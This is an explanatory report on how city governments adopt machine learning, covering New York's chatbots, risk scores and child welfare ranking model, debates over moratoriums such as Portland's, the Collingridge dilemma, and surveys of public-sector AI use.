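# How Cities Are Adopting Machine Learning, and What the Early Stage Means for Governance

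## What cities use machine learning for, and what an early stage is

City governments run the services that residents use most often, including street repair, water supply, building inspection, permits, policing and firefighting. Some, including New York's, also investigate reports of child abuse. Much of this work consists of small decisions about what to handle first and who should handle it. A fire department that cannot inspect every building this month has to choose which ones to inspect first, and someone has to read each complaint and send it to the office that can fix the problem. Many cities now use machine learning to help with these decisions and with the related paperwork and questions.

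Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict, rank, classify or generate. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule, such as "inspect the oldest buildings first". An analyst using machine learning instead gives a program thousands of records of past cases and their outcomes, and the program calculates which features tended to go with which outcome. The result is called a model, and the records used to build it are its training data. Analysts normally hold back some records as test data, to check how well the model does on cases it wasn't built from.

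Many city models produce a risk score, a number for how likely some outcome is for a person, case or place. To build one, analysts need a recorded outcome for the model to predict, called a label. Often the city has no record of the outcome it cares about, so the model predicts another recorded outcome in its place, called a proxy label. For example, a city that wants to prevent food poisoning knows little about who fell ill and from which kitchen, but it has years of inspectors' findings, so it can use violations as the proxy. A model can predict its proxy very well and still do badly at predicting the outcome the city cares about.

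Generative AI is machine learning that produces text, images, audio or code. Chatbots are one example. A city that uses OpenAI's ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot usually doesn't supply training data or choose a label, because the vendor has already built the model. A city employee uses it by typing a request.

### Five kinds of use

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and sorted the tools they described into five groups by purpose. According to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026), New York is one of the few cities that publish which algorithms their agencies use, so it offers examples of all five. The details below come from the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), in which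 agencies describe their own tools, so it is good evidence of what the tools are for but weaker evidence of how well they work.

Cities use machine learning to communicate with residents through translation, chatbots and help with 311 systems, which US residents use to make non-emergency requests and complaints by phone, web or app. New York's youth department has run a chatbot since 2020, which now receives about 2,100 requests a day. The software classifies what the resident wants, searches a collection of answers that staff maintain, and returns the best match, though it can pick the wrong answer. The city's MyCity chatbot, which opened in September 2023 for businesses and residents, instead composed its answers with a generative model, which can produce statements that no employee wrote. The city shut it down in February 2026. Some cities are now connecting chatbots to their map data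 so that residents can ask questions about places (Quinlan, 2026, *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension*).

In law enforcement, the interviewed cities used licence plate readers, gunshot detection and software that recognises objects in video. New York's police have used a gunshot detector called ShotSpotter since 2015. It analyses sounds, locates their source and passes possible gunfire to acoustic experts. Police receive notifications only for confirmed shots. Another police tool, Patternizr, compares complaints of burglary, robbery and grand larceny and estimates the probability that a complaint belongs to a pattern of linked crimes. It was trained on patterns that analysts found by hand between 2006 and 2015, and an analyst still judges whether each proposed link is real.

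Uses in streets and planning include tracking accidents and routing snow ploughs. New York's environmental department began using FloodVision in September 2025 to estimate from road camera footage whether a street has flooded and how deep the water is. Some older systems in this group are borderline under the definition. Since 2011, for example, the city has used a program to adjust traffic signals in midtown Manhattan according to measured travel times, but it lists no training data for that program.

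Risk scores matter most in the group of uses that support official decisions. The New York Fire Department uses them to schedule inspections among roughly 330,000 buildings. One model estimates the probability of a structural fire from past incidents, housing characteristics and 311 data. The department combines that estimate with a ratio for the risk of civilian injury or death to give each building a score from one (highest risk) to nine (lowest).

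Office work is the most ordinary of the five uses. New York's emergency managers have used Copilot to put safety advice into plainer language, and the youth department uses the free version of ChatGPT to shorten social media captions. *AI Chatbots Assist With Central Oregon Government Work* (Franke, 2026) reports that local governments there say chatbots have saved them hours of staff time on documents, emails and press releases.

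Systems grouped by purpose can differ widely in what is at stake for residents. School bus routing and child welfare, for example, both count as decision support. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) instead divides 30 US cases into systems for control (detecting violations, imposing sanctions, monitoring people) and systems for support (widening access to services, reducing paperwork). Cities mostly used AI for services and everyday operations, though police tools such as facial recognition are an exception, while federal bodies leaned towards control. Dedyaev looked for recurring patterns and did not draw a representative sample, so the cases show a tendency but can't be used to estimate percentages.

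### From prediction to generation

*Between Hype and Reality* (Chu, 2026) recounts how a resident in 1970 reported a pothole by filling in a form at a municipal office. Over the following decades cities replaced counters with websites, paper forms with databases and one-off phone calls with 311 systems. This gave them large stores of searchable records, which the predictive tools of the 2010s used. In New York, the police began using Patternizr in 2016, the child welfare agency its ranking model in 2018 and the fire department its building scores in 2019. None of the three agencies lists a vendor for its tool. Each model needed years of local records and analysts who could work with them, so many smaller places could not take on this kind of project.

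Generative tools removed much of that requirement. New York's public schools had one in May 2023, several mayoral offices began using ChatGPT from March 2024, and in December 2025 the city's 311 app began suggesting a complaint category from a resident's photograph. Small cities followed. In October 2026, Thomasville, North Carolina, announced that all its staff would soon have access to a program called GovAI (Moody, 2026, *Thomasville implements AI program for city employees*). Staff in Kamloops, British Columbia, built their own chatbot, and the city is considering whether it could sell the tool to other municipalities (Landry, 2026, *Kamloops city staff build their own AI chatbot*). Kamloops is unusual in building its own tool, since five of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not develop AI themselves. Cities have also continued to adopt predictive models. During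 2025, New York agencies began using models that score the risk of tenant harassment in a building and the risk that a person leaving jail will return.

### One tool from data to decision

New York's child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, handles about 50,000 investigations a year. A separate quality assurance unit checks whether investigators do their work properly, but it can review only about 3,000 investigations a year, or 6%. Since May 2018 the agency has used a model to choose which ones to review. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation publishes the agency's account of how the model works.

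The model was trained and tested on the agency's own records of investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022. These records cover earlier investigations, which begin with a call to a state register of abuse reports, and children's time in foster care. The agency used 815,284 observations (80%) for training and the other 205,241 for testing. At 50,000 investigations a year, eleven years would give about 550,000, so each observation is presumably a child rather than a whole investigation. The agency does not report the test result alongside these figures. For two of its other models, it made sure that no family appeared in both the training and test data, but it mentions no such step for this one. Without that step, a test can overstate how well a model performs on new families, because some of the test families were also in the training data.

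On day 10 of an open investigation, the model estimates for each child the likelihood of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The investigation takes the highest score among the children, so if three siblings score 2%, 3% and 11%, its score is 11%. Other things being equal, a family with more children is therefore more likely to get a high score. The agency ranks the open investigations by score, and the unit reviews those at the top. The cut-off depends on the unit's capacity rather than on a fixed score that marks a case as dangerous, so it would be lower with twice as many reviewers.

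Reviewers then look for gaps in required documentation or practice. When they find one, they raise it with the field office running the investigation and later check that the office has closed it. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, and the agency states that it uses the tool only to choose cases for review, not to inform decisions about services or interventions for a family. This limits the effect of a wrong score, since a family ranked too high gets an extra check on its investigator's work and a family ranked too low misses that check. However, reviewers who know how the unit selects cases can still tell that every case they receive ranked high.

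Elsewhere, caseworkers do see such scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examined verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own judgement, they said the model relied heavily on history and did not account for context, and they seldom changed their decision. Showing staff a score may therefore influence decisions less than supporters or critics expect. In New York, the ranking has its effect earlier, when it determines which cases get a second look.

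The label needs the most care because the agency calls the outcome "severe harm", but the model predicts a substantiated allegation. That requires someone to notice and report the harm, and an investigator to find enough evidence. Unreported abuse is missing from the data, so the model treats that child as unharmed. An investigator can also substantiate an allegation in error. The score therefore forecasts what the child welfare system will record, and these records cannot be used to tell how closely that matches what will happen to the child. Policy changes also alter the records. Partly for that reason, the agency retrained the model in 2025 and extended it to families on an alternative track called CARES, which takes a growing share of cases.

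These restrictions do not apply to the agency's other tools. In February 2025 it began using a model that scores children about 100 days into prevention services for families, which sound voluntary but are closely watched. Senior staff use the scores to decide which families' planning conferences an agency specialist will attend, and the specialist may discuss changes to the family's services there. The model can therefore affect a family much more directly than the first tool does. The agency's use of AI is also politically contested, as the title of Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) shows.

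### Stages of adoption

Adoption of a single tool can occur in several stages. Individual use means that staff use the tool on their own initiative, whether or not the city has adopted it. A pilot is a limited trial before a decision on regular use. Regular use in one department means that the tool has become part of that department's routine. Citywide use means that staff or residents generally have access to the tool, as Thomasville intends for its employees.

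Each move to a new stage can require different things of an organisation. In *Exploring artificial intelligence adoption in public organizations*, Neumann, Guirguis and Steiner compared eight Swiss public bodies by interviewing 17 people in 2020 and 2021, before the current generative tools existed. They placed each body on a scale of overall AI experience and rated how much various factors mattered at each level.

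| Level of experience | Organisations | Factors of high importance |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing: still discovering the technology | a national ministry, a regional agency, two municipalities | project structure, collaboration, motivation of individual staff |
| Determined: at least one advanced project | a national ministry, a regional agency | advantage over conventional technology, business case, top management support, change management, strategy, budget, employees, collaboration, readiness of users |
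| Managed: defined AI processes throughout | two state-owned enterprises | advantage over conventional technology, business case, top management support, collaboration, relations between the units that build and use a tool |

According to this account, a city needs only a motivated employee and a capable partner to start a simple project, typically a chatbot. Going further requires money, staff and support from senior managers. Outside pressures such as competition and regulation mattered little at most levels.

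The pattern is plausible, but eight cases are weak evidence for it. Neumann and colleagues compared different organisations rather than following any of them from one level to the next. The two most experienced were national enterprises with more than 30,000 and more than 60,000 employees, so size and legal form could explain some of what looks like change over time. The interviewees were also assessing their own projects. The lower end of the table is the relevant part for cities, because both municipalities were there, each with a single chatbot. The larger municipality's chatbot had not reached its goals but was already in regular service, so an organisation at an early level can still have a well-established tool.

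A large city can also be at every stage at once, because its departments adopt tools separately, with their own budgets, tasks and staff. In 2025, New York's child welfare agency was using its ranking model daily, while the city's technology office tested Copilot with 50 trial licences from June to August. The environmental department used a free version of Google's Gemini once, to help make an icon for a noise app. Machine translation had served the whole of the city's website since 2013. There may be nobody in a city who knows about all of its uses. One employee told Johnson and colleagues that their city "has never purchased anything AI related", while others in the same city said that it had.

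A single label such as "early adopter" therefore describes a city poorly, and "early" can refer to a city's rules as well as its use of tools. A city is at an early stage of use when most of its tools are still in individual use or pilots. It is at an early stage of governance when it has yet to settle who approves a tool, who checks it and what happens when it fails. The employees in the seven US cities were referring to governance when they spoke of "early days". All seven cities already used AI tools, but some employees were still overseeing their first purchase of AI by competitive bidding or carrying out their first risk assessments. Governance can lag behind use by years. New York's police, for example, had been using facial recognition since October 2011.

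## Three views of what cities should do at this stage

City officials, researchers and advocates often agree that governance of machine learning lags behind its use, but they disagree about what a city should do first. Some want cities to adopt useful tools now and improve their rules as they learn. Others want elected councils to set rules before departments buy or use any more tools. A third group thinks most local governments lack the staff to do either well, and would start by training staff and building their skill in purchasing. Many people hold parts of more than one view.

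### Adopt now and learn from use

The case for early adoption starts from the state of city services without AI. Chu, a former chief of staff to Boston's mayor, writes with Alicia Rouault that governments' technical infrastructure aged and their workforces shrank as services went online. Governments treated each improvement as a one-off capital project, so systems that were new a few years ago are already a burden to maintain. More residents than ever lose essential services they still qualify for because they missed an administrative step. If services are in this state, a year of delay also harms people. For example, if a tool could spot a missing document in an application before the deadline, everyone who applied while the city deliberated would go without that help.

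Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis and deputy mayor of New York, now directs a Harvard programme that promotes data projects in local government. In *Next Level Responsiveness*, he and Swope (2026) argue that Americans trust local governments more than the federal government, but that a city loses that trust if it can't deal with local problems. Mayors therefore "should adopt those technologies that make government more responsive". In their view, a responsive city keeps track of what residents care about and acts before residents have to complain, which goes beyond completing transactions such as patching a pothole after a 311 complaint, however quickly.

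Goldsmith and Swope expect AI to help partly because it makes information easier to collect and read. Cameras on city buses can find potholes and unploughed streets without anyone calling 311. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, 8,000 of the city's 75,000 residents answered an open-ended question about the next 25 years, and software from Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, sorted the answers into themes. AI also lets people without technical training analyse data. A city employee could ask in plain language what might explain the rat complaints on one street, and the software would search records of restaurant inspections, rubbish collection and street lighting. Cities rarely have enough data analysts, so they see AI as a source of capacity that many cities lack.

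Their fullest example is Sugar Land, Texas, a Houston suburb of 120,000. Surveys run through Zencity's software showed high satisfaction with every service except public transport. The city began to subsidise an on-demand van service, and satisfaction with public transport rose 50% in later surveys. When new council members questioned the $10 million investment, the city manager produced an automated analysis of public comments that showed continued support. This is a good example of a city acting on what residents told it, but a weaker example of AI's usefulness, because an ordinary survey could have found the problem and vans addressed it. AI contributed most clearly afterwards, when the manager had to defend the spending. Goldsmith and Swope do not say whether the gain in satisfaction was worth the money.

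Supporters of early adoption can also argue that a city learns from trying a tool on a small scale and can stop if the tool disappoints, although Goldsmith and Swope do not make this argument. In March 2026 Seattle's new mayor, Katie Wilson, paused the citywide rollout of Microsoft's Copilot to employees, according to Oregon Today News' *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city’s AI chatbot adoption* (2026). Her predecessor, Bruce Harrell, had announced an ambitious AI plan only the year before. New York closed its MyCity chatbot, but only after it had been open to the public for more than two years. That delay shows a weakness in the argument, because although a city can usually end a trial, somebody has to notice the problem and be willing to act on it.

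Experience can also improve the rules. In Bend, Oregon, information security manager Adam Young told the Bend Source that the city realised "employees are using this" when ChatGPT became popular, and began working out how they could use it safely. Bend now restricts staff to one chatbot, Copilot, which Young calls a "real productivity boost" for many of them. A council that wrote rules before anyone used chatbots might have focused on large purchases and overlooked employees using free chatbot accounts in their browsers.

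These supporters attach conditions. Goldsmith and Swope write that public trust will not follow automatically from new technology. Employees need training and the freedom to use the tools, and managers need to measure whether residents are satisfied with their roads, rather than how many potholes the city has filled. Chu considers progress with AI to be limited by the strength of the workers and operations that support it. For example, if a permit office has too few reviewers, software that helps applicants submit complete forms will speed up the first step, but the forms will then wait for a reviewer.

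### Set rules before use

In November 2026 Jamie Dunphy, the president of the city council in Portland, Oregon, proposed that the city stop taking on new AI tools for about a year. "I think we probably should have AI," he said at a press conference reported in The Portland Focal's *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026), but he wants the city to prepare first. Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we just need a year to get our house in order".

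Dunphy's main concern is personal data. He told OPB that the city "asks a lot of our citizens" when it collects information about their lives, and that it lacks the safeguards to protect their privacy and civil rights. Unlike a shop's customers, residents who distrust how the city uses their data can't go elsewhere when they need a building permit or have to report a burglary.

Other supporters of a pause worry about commitments that are hard to undo. The Portland Focal's *Portland City Council to Weigh One-Year Moratorium on New AI Tools in Government* (2026) reports that unnamed supporters say a pause would keep the city from locking itself into expensive contracts and opaque systems before it has clear rules. A tool can also become hard to remove once a department has reorganised its work around it and stopped training people in the old method, because removing it then disrupts the service.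 The same article describes labour unions and community groups who fear automated decisions in housing, policing and social services. An error in these areas can do lasting damage to someone with little money or time to contest it.

The proposal would stop the city from adopting new AI software or renewing current pilots unless the council granted a specific exemption, according to OPB. Systems the city considers low risk, such as email sorting and defence against cyberattacks, would be exempt. The police already have a pilot that searches suspects' phone contents and online profiles for child sexual abuse material. Dunphy said it could continue within its present scope, but the police could not extend it to, for example, retail theft. In effect, the council would take over decisions about new and expanded uses that city staff now make.

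Portland already has rules for AI. City spokesperson Alison Perkins told OPB that staff review every new tool, and that higher risks bring more review and more safeguards. Dunphy doubts that all bureaus follow the process consistently. There is some support for his doubt: the newspaper Street Roots found in October that the police planned to use Copilot although the city administration had explicitly prohibited it. Police Chief Bob Day did not address that finding in a statement to The Portland Focal about the moratorium. He instead gave a practical argument for early adoption, saying the bureau looks for ways to work more efficiently, "particularly given our challenge with staffing levels".

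It is less clear what a year would achieve. Dunphy wants time for a new data and privacy office to assess how AI affects services and to write a framework. The council created that office in 2025, and its tasks include limiting uncontrolled sharing of personal information and the reuse of city data to develop AI. By late November 2026 the city had not hired a director. Portland began making rules on the subject before the office existed, and traces its definition of automated decision systems to a 2019 resolution on privacy and a 2023 resolution on surveillance. A moratorium could push the city to finish its rules. But if the office still had no director after twelve months, the council would face the same choice again, and residents would have waited a year for any tool that worked.

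The council spent about 55 minutes on the proposal on 2 December 2026, according to the timings in Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026). The proposal's official title describes a temporary moratorium on both "procurement and implementation" of AI, so it would cover more than purchases. Windowbox's links to the city's records mark three other ordinances from that meeting as passed but not this one, so the council presumably did not adopt it that day.

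In November, councillors in Somerville, Massachusetts, instead introduced a draft ordinance that would regulate the city's use of AI and ban both AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions (Cortez, 2026, *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use*). It makes sense to start with these uses because a police report can become evidence against the person it describes, and a family wrongly refused a home may win an appeal after someone else has moved in. A targeted ban lets the city continue harmless uses, but it requires councillors to decide now which uses are too dangerous, whereas Portland's moratorium would give staff a year to work that out.

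A city that sets rules first can still treat them as provisional. Ashley Shade, the council president in North Adams, Massachusetts, spent more than a year drafting a chapter of the city code on AI, fairness and equity. Shade borrowed from several other communities' ordinances but found none in the country quite like the draft, and told a committee that it is "a starting point" for others to build on, as iBerkshires' *North Adams Looks to Regulate AI Use in Public Systems* reports.

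A further problem with having elected councils decide first is that departments may not obey them. Since 2021, Boston has required its police to get the council's permission before acquiring surveillance technology. Police officials repeatedly acquired and used such tools without it, according to Miller (2026), in *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech*. In September 2026, all but one councillor signed on to a stricter version of the ordinance. The Boston case seems to be partly a reason for tougher rules and partly a sign that rules alone achieve little, since a council can't enforce a permission requirement if it learns about purchases only after the police have made them.

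In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the city council passed a temporary ordinance in September to keep licence plate cameras from the company Flock switched off. Councillor Shane Burgo said he wanted "tangible" regulation within months, not a permanent ban (Lennon, 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*). The mayor, who is also elected, vetoed the ordinance and proposed his own rules, which he said could become "the national model". A lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed (Bianchi, 2026, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*). Both the mayor and the council wanted rules for the cameras, but only the council insisted on keeping them off in the meantime.

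Some critics have a more basic objection that more preparation would not resolve. Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, told a Philadelphia council committee that the AI industry is on a path of "unbridled commercial surveillance". Finn (2025), in *Public Policymaking on AI*, urged the city to invest in people instead of corporate power. If the vendors' business is the problem, even a well-run, fully staffed privacy office would have reason to refuse many of their products.

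### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, businesses, jobs and routines depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody could then have confidently foreseen what cars would do to cities, and people had already built their cities around cars by the time the effects were clear.

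A city chatbot follows the same course on a small scale. In its first week, the city can replace it easily, but nobody knows which questions it gets wrong. Five years later, the city may have a long record of its mistakes, but the chatbot is harder to replace because the staff who used to answer those questions have moved to other jobs.

People who want early adoption think cities know too little about machine learning and expect them to learn by using it. Those who want rules first are worried about losing control, and want to act while the city can still refuse. Each approach somewhat worsens the problem that the other is meant to solve, because using the systems makes a city dependent on them and its arrangements harder to change, while a pause delays some of the evidence needed to write good rules.

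Collingridge advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer options they can correct later, where errors come to light quickly and cost little to fix. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A city might follow his advice by signing a short contract, keeping the right to take its data back, and having staff keep the old procedure in working order during the trial. Someone also has to look for errors. This advice would allow much of what supporters of adoption want, but it would rule out a large purchase that the city merely calls a pilot.

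The dilemma fits some city tools better than others. It assumes that a tool's effects are still unknown, which is no longer very convincing for facial recognition or licence plate readers, because police have used them for many years. A council considering them can study their long record elsewhere. Generative tools are closer to what Collingridge described. They also change when the vendor replaces the underlying model, so what a city learned from an earlier version may no longer be true.

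### Build capacity first

Arguments about moratoriums and privacy offices assume a city has enough staff to run them. In *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (2026), Elise Silva, Beth Schwanke and Joy Ruff start with places that don't. Silva and Schwanke work at Pitt Cyber, a University of Pittsburgh institute, and Ruff runs the Local Government Academy, a nonprofit that educates local officials. Pennsylvania has 2,555 municipalities, and nearly 90% of them have fewer than 10,000 residents. In these boroughs, townships and small cities, a handful of employees handle everything from purchasing to payroll. If an ordinance required an impact assessment, a structured review of a tool's likely effects, the work would go to someone who already has several other jobs.

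They attribute the gap between use and governance to the different things each requires. An employee can use AI just by opening a browser, but to govern it, a borough needs someone who knows which information staff must not type into a chatbot, can judge a vendor's promises, and has time to check the results. Use can therefore spread without any government decision. More than a quarter of the officials Silva and colleagues surveyed said they used free personal accounts for work. A moratorium on purchases would not affect this use, because nobody buys anything, and such a small office would struggle to police even a full ban.

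Silva and colleagues asked their 35 respondents what would help them adopt AI responsibly. Half named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier, ahead of money. Respondents most wanted to see how nearby governments use AI, along with basic training in everyday office work. Formal reports and written guidance were much less popular than live exchange with peers. Silva and colleagues conclude that local governments "do not want another framework".

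That phrase slightly overstates the respondents' answers. Most had no policy on generative AI, and more than half of those without one said it would be valuable to have one. They did want rules, but they wanted help writing a policy that a small office could follow. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this and say their findings do not contradict the case for policy research. Someone still has to work out what a good policy contains before a trainer can teach it.

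Peer exchange is attractive because municipalities can learn from each other's tests. If one borough tests software that takes minutes at public meetings and finds that it gets residents' names wrong, it can tell its neighbours, who then don't need to run their own tests. Silva and colleagues would use existing networks, including state municipal associations, universities and councils of governments, which are regional bodies through which municipalities cooperate. The obvious risk is that officials may pass on enthusiasm as readily as evidence, particularly if none of them has measured the results.

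Purchasing skill is also part of this view. A government that can't build its own AI has the most influence over a tool just before it signs the contract, when it can still ask for a test or walk away. To use that influence, it needs someone on staff who knows what to ask. Silva and colleagues caution that current discussions of procurement standards, model evaluations and big-city pilots assume more staff and money than small governments have. Better standards would therefore help these governments only if another body did much of the checking, or if the standards were simple enough for a part-time purchasing officer to use.

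The survey is limited as evidence. Its respondents were few and chose to take part, as its authors point out. They were mostly senior staff, who know what would make their own work easier but may not know what would best protect residents. A clerk may sensibly ask for a course on summarising documents, but that course would not prepare anyone to assess a camera system that a company offers to the police. Ruff's organisation also provides the kind of education that the article recommends. The recommendation may still be right, and the point about the size of most local governments doesn't depend on the survey.

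It is harder to decide what a government should do while it builds capacity. Building capacity first implies that use can wait, but Silva and colleagues describe offices where it has already begun. The Swiss comparison by Neumann and colleagues also suggests that simple projects require far less of an organisation than advanced ones. If that is right, a small government could reasonably let staff draft letters with an approved chatbot while they learn, and put off systems that score or monitor residents.

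### Where the views meet and what divides them

The three views differ less in their proposals than in their labels. Dunphy wants Portland to use AI eventually, and Burgo did not seek a permanent ban on cameras in New Bedford. Goldsmith and Swope, who are the most enthusiastic about adoption, say that employees need training. Silva and colleagues worry that the harms of ungoverned use, such as leaked data, biased results and lost trust, will fall on the governments least able to handle them. A similar worry is behind Portland's moratorium. Portland's plan depends on an office that the city has not yet staffed, so even a strict rules-first approach needs capacity.

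Some cities combine the views deliberately. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tells employees how to use generative AI safely in guidelines it calls a "living document", which its technology department will revise as laws change and staff learn (City of Cambridge, 2025). The city has set rules while staff use the tools, and it expects each to affect the other. This approach suits staff guidelines because a department can rewrite them quickly. An ordinance takes longer to change, so it can fall behind the technology, but it also makes it harder for a department to loosen its own rules.

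The City of Berkeley's *The Berkeley Rule* (2026), an item for the California city's council, goes further and puts all three priorities into one list of ten principles, including "Modernize City Services", "Defend Civil Liberties" and "Protect and Prepare Our Workforce". Almost anyone could endorse these principles together, but the three views conflict over specific decisions, such as whether a particular pilot may continue next month. The item only encourages staff and commissions to consider the principles, so a department could consider civil liberties, buy the cameras anyway, and still follow the item.

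As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that half of the tools a city might adopt would each bring $100,000 of benefit a year, and the other half would each do $100,000 of harm a year until the city dropped them. A one-year pause would then cost the city an average of $50,000 in lost benefit for every tool it delays.

The savings from the pause depend on how long the city would be stuck with a bad tool. If it could drop one after three months, each bad tool would do $25,000 of harm, or $12,500 averaged over all the tools. Even a perfect review could save no more than that, which is less than the pause would cost, so the city should adopt and learn. If a contract tied the city to a bad tool for five years, the average harm would be $250,000, and a perfect review would save far more than the pause cost. But if the office in charge of the review had few staff and caught only one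 bad tool in ten, the pause would save only $25,000, again less than it cost. On these assumptions, each view is right for a different kind of city.

The calculation treats a dollar of benefit and a dollar of harm as equal whoever receives them, an assumption many supporters of rules would reject. A tool might save thousands of applicants ten minutes each and wrongly deny a few families a home. The total could look favourable even if those families had the least power to object. People who agreed on every number could still disagree about whether to accept the trade-off, because it matters who the errors harm as well as how many there are.

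The case for adoption holds only if tools usually deliver what vendors and officials promise, since a city loses little by waiting for a tool that doesn't work. The case for a pause depends on whether reviews and purchasing rules catch bad tools in practice, including in departments that would rather not ask permission. It also requires most use to pass through channels that a council controls, which is doubtful because staff can use free accounts. Building capacity works only if training changes what staff buy and how they check it.

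Whether one city's results hold in another matters to all three views. If they do, a city that pauses can learn from its neighbours' trials without exposing its own residents to the mistakes, and a borough of 6,000 people may never need to run a test itself. If results depend heavily on local data and staff, peer exchange loses much of its value and a paused city learns little from watching others. Each city would have to run its own trials, and its residents would bear the risk.

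## How far adoption has gone, and why the counts disagree

The dispute over what cities should do first depends partly on how much AI they already use and how much of that use followed a formal decision. Published figures for AI use in government range from under 2% to 95%. Most of these figures can be true at once because researchers asked different people different questions. Many employees use generative AI, far fewer say their employer has adopted AI, and many governments still have no policy on it.

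### What employees report

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of the gap between staff using AI and employers adopting it. The researchers, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. They asked whether respondents had used AI at work and, separately, whether their organisation had adopted it.

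| Region | Had used generative AI | Said their organisation had adopted AI | Worked in local government |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | just over 50% | 35% |
| United States | 70% | 32% | 33% |
| European Union | 65% | 19% | 26% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% | 47% |

Of the EU respondents, 65% had used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. At least 46% had therefore used it in organisations that, as far as they knew, had not adopted AI. They weren't necessarily breaking any rules, since an employer can let staff use a chatbot without adopting one.

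These figures describe city halls only loosely. About 150 of the 568 people in the EU sample worked in local government, and 41% of the sample worked in education, where the gap was widest (86% had used AI and 22% reported adoption). Respondents in "legislation and governance" are probably closer to a city's office staff. In the EU, 57% of them had used AI and 16% reported adoption, but in the UK the figures were 51% and 42%, a gap of only 9 points. Both groups were small, about 50 people in the EU and 80 in the UK.

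Esnaashari and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and did not weight the answers to match the workforce. They warn that people on Prolific may be more comfortable with technology than their colleagues. Their figures for use also include people who have stopped using AI. Across all regions, 63% were using some form of AI and another 11% had stopped.

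A US survey two months earlier produced a much lower figure. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) reports that 46% of 2,000 state and local employees said they used AI tools in their work, whereas 74% of the US respondents on Prolific had used some form of AI. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the employees for the MissionSquare Research Institute between 3 and 6 January 2025, and it did weight the answers.

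Recruitment probably explains part of that difference, but the question's wording matters too. When Morning Consult asked the same 2,000 people how often they "interact with AI tools" in their work, 39% answered "never". About 61% therefore interacted with AI at least monthly, 15 points more than said they used it. Some people presumably don't count accepting a suggested email reply as using AI.

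Most of this use was voluntary. While 34% said their employer required it, 56% called it their team's own preference. Young puts the share who had received training at 28% in the report's summary and 38% in its body. The higher figure is probably right, because Young later said in ICMA's *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace* that about 60% had received none. As in the EU sample, schools are heavily represented. Of the respondents, 42% worked in primary and secondary education, which in much of the US is not the city government's responsibility.

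Later US surveys also give different figures. Gallup found that 43% of public employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17% in mid-2023, according to Smart Cities Dive. Only 21% used it several times a week or more. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, surveyed more than 1,000 civil servants and found that one in four used generative AI for work. NYSAC, New York State's association of counties, surveyed 299 county employees in December 2025 and January 2026, and 63% said they were using at least one generative tool.

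Adoption was near the top of this range in the small Pennsylvania governments that Silva and colleagues surveyed in 2026, where two thirds of the 35 respondents used generative AI at least monthly. More than half said their workplace had rolled out a tool such as Copilot. About two fifths, the largest group, described their leaders' position on AI as neutral or unclear.

### What governments report about themselves

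Surveys of officials who answer for a whole government vary even more. ICMA, the US association of city and county managers, received 635 responses to its survey *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* in April and May 2024, mostly from chief administrators and their deputies. Of the respondents, 51% said their government used AI for none of the purposes on ICMA's list. About 48% called AI a low priority, another 19% called it no priority, and 9% reported an organisation-wide policy or strategy. People sometimes attribute the survey to the University of Maryland, which hosts a copy of the results.

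These answers are now over two years old, and the list probably lowered the count. It covered areas such as transport, energy, water and public safety, but had no entry for writing or summarising documents. A manager who wanted to report a chatbot had to describe it under "other", and many of the 100 written answers were about drafting letters, press releases and grant applications. A manager whose staff used ChatGPT every day could reasonably have ticked "none of these" instead. But the list gave smart water meters as an example of AI, although a meter can send readings to the utility without any machine learning.

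English councils seemed far more advanced less than a year later. In the Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025), which surveyed heads of IT and other responsible officers between December 2024 and February 2025, 95% said their council was using or exploring AI. But 52% placed their council "at the beginning of its journey", 22% said it was developing its capacity, and only 21% chose one of the two levels that clearly describe established use. Yet about 83% could name the year their council first deployed AI. The adoption rate for these councils is therefore 95%, about 83% or 21%, depending on which answer is counted.

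The results cover only 104 of the 317 English councils, and about 31 of those had not updated the answers they gave to the original survey in early 2024. The 99 that were using or exploring AI make up 31% of all English councils. If every council that did not reply was also using or exploring it, the true share would be 98%. The true share is probably towards the top of that range. In early 2025 the County Councils Network found that 85% of the 37 larger authorities it surveyed were using AI and the rest were trialling or considering it, according to UKAuthority's *County councils face barriers in deploying AI*. But the association's survey is not enough by itself to establish this, and district councils, the smallest type, were the least likely to reply.

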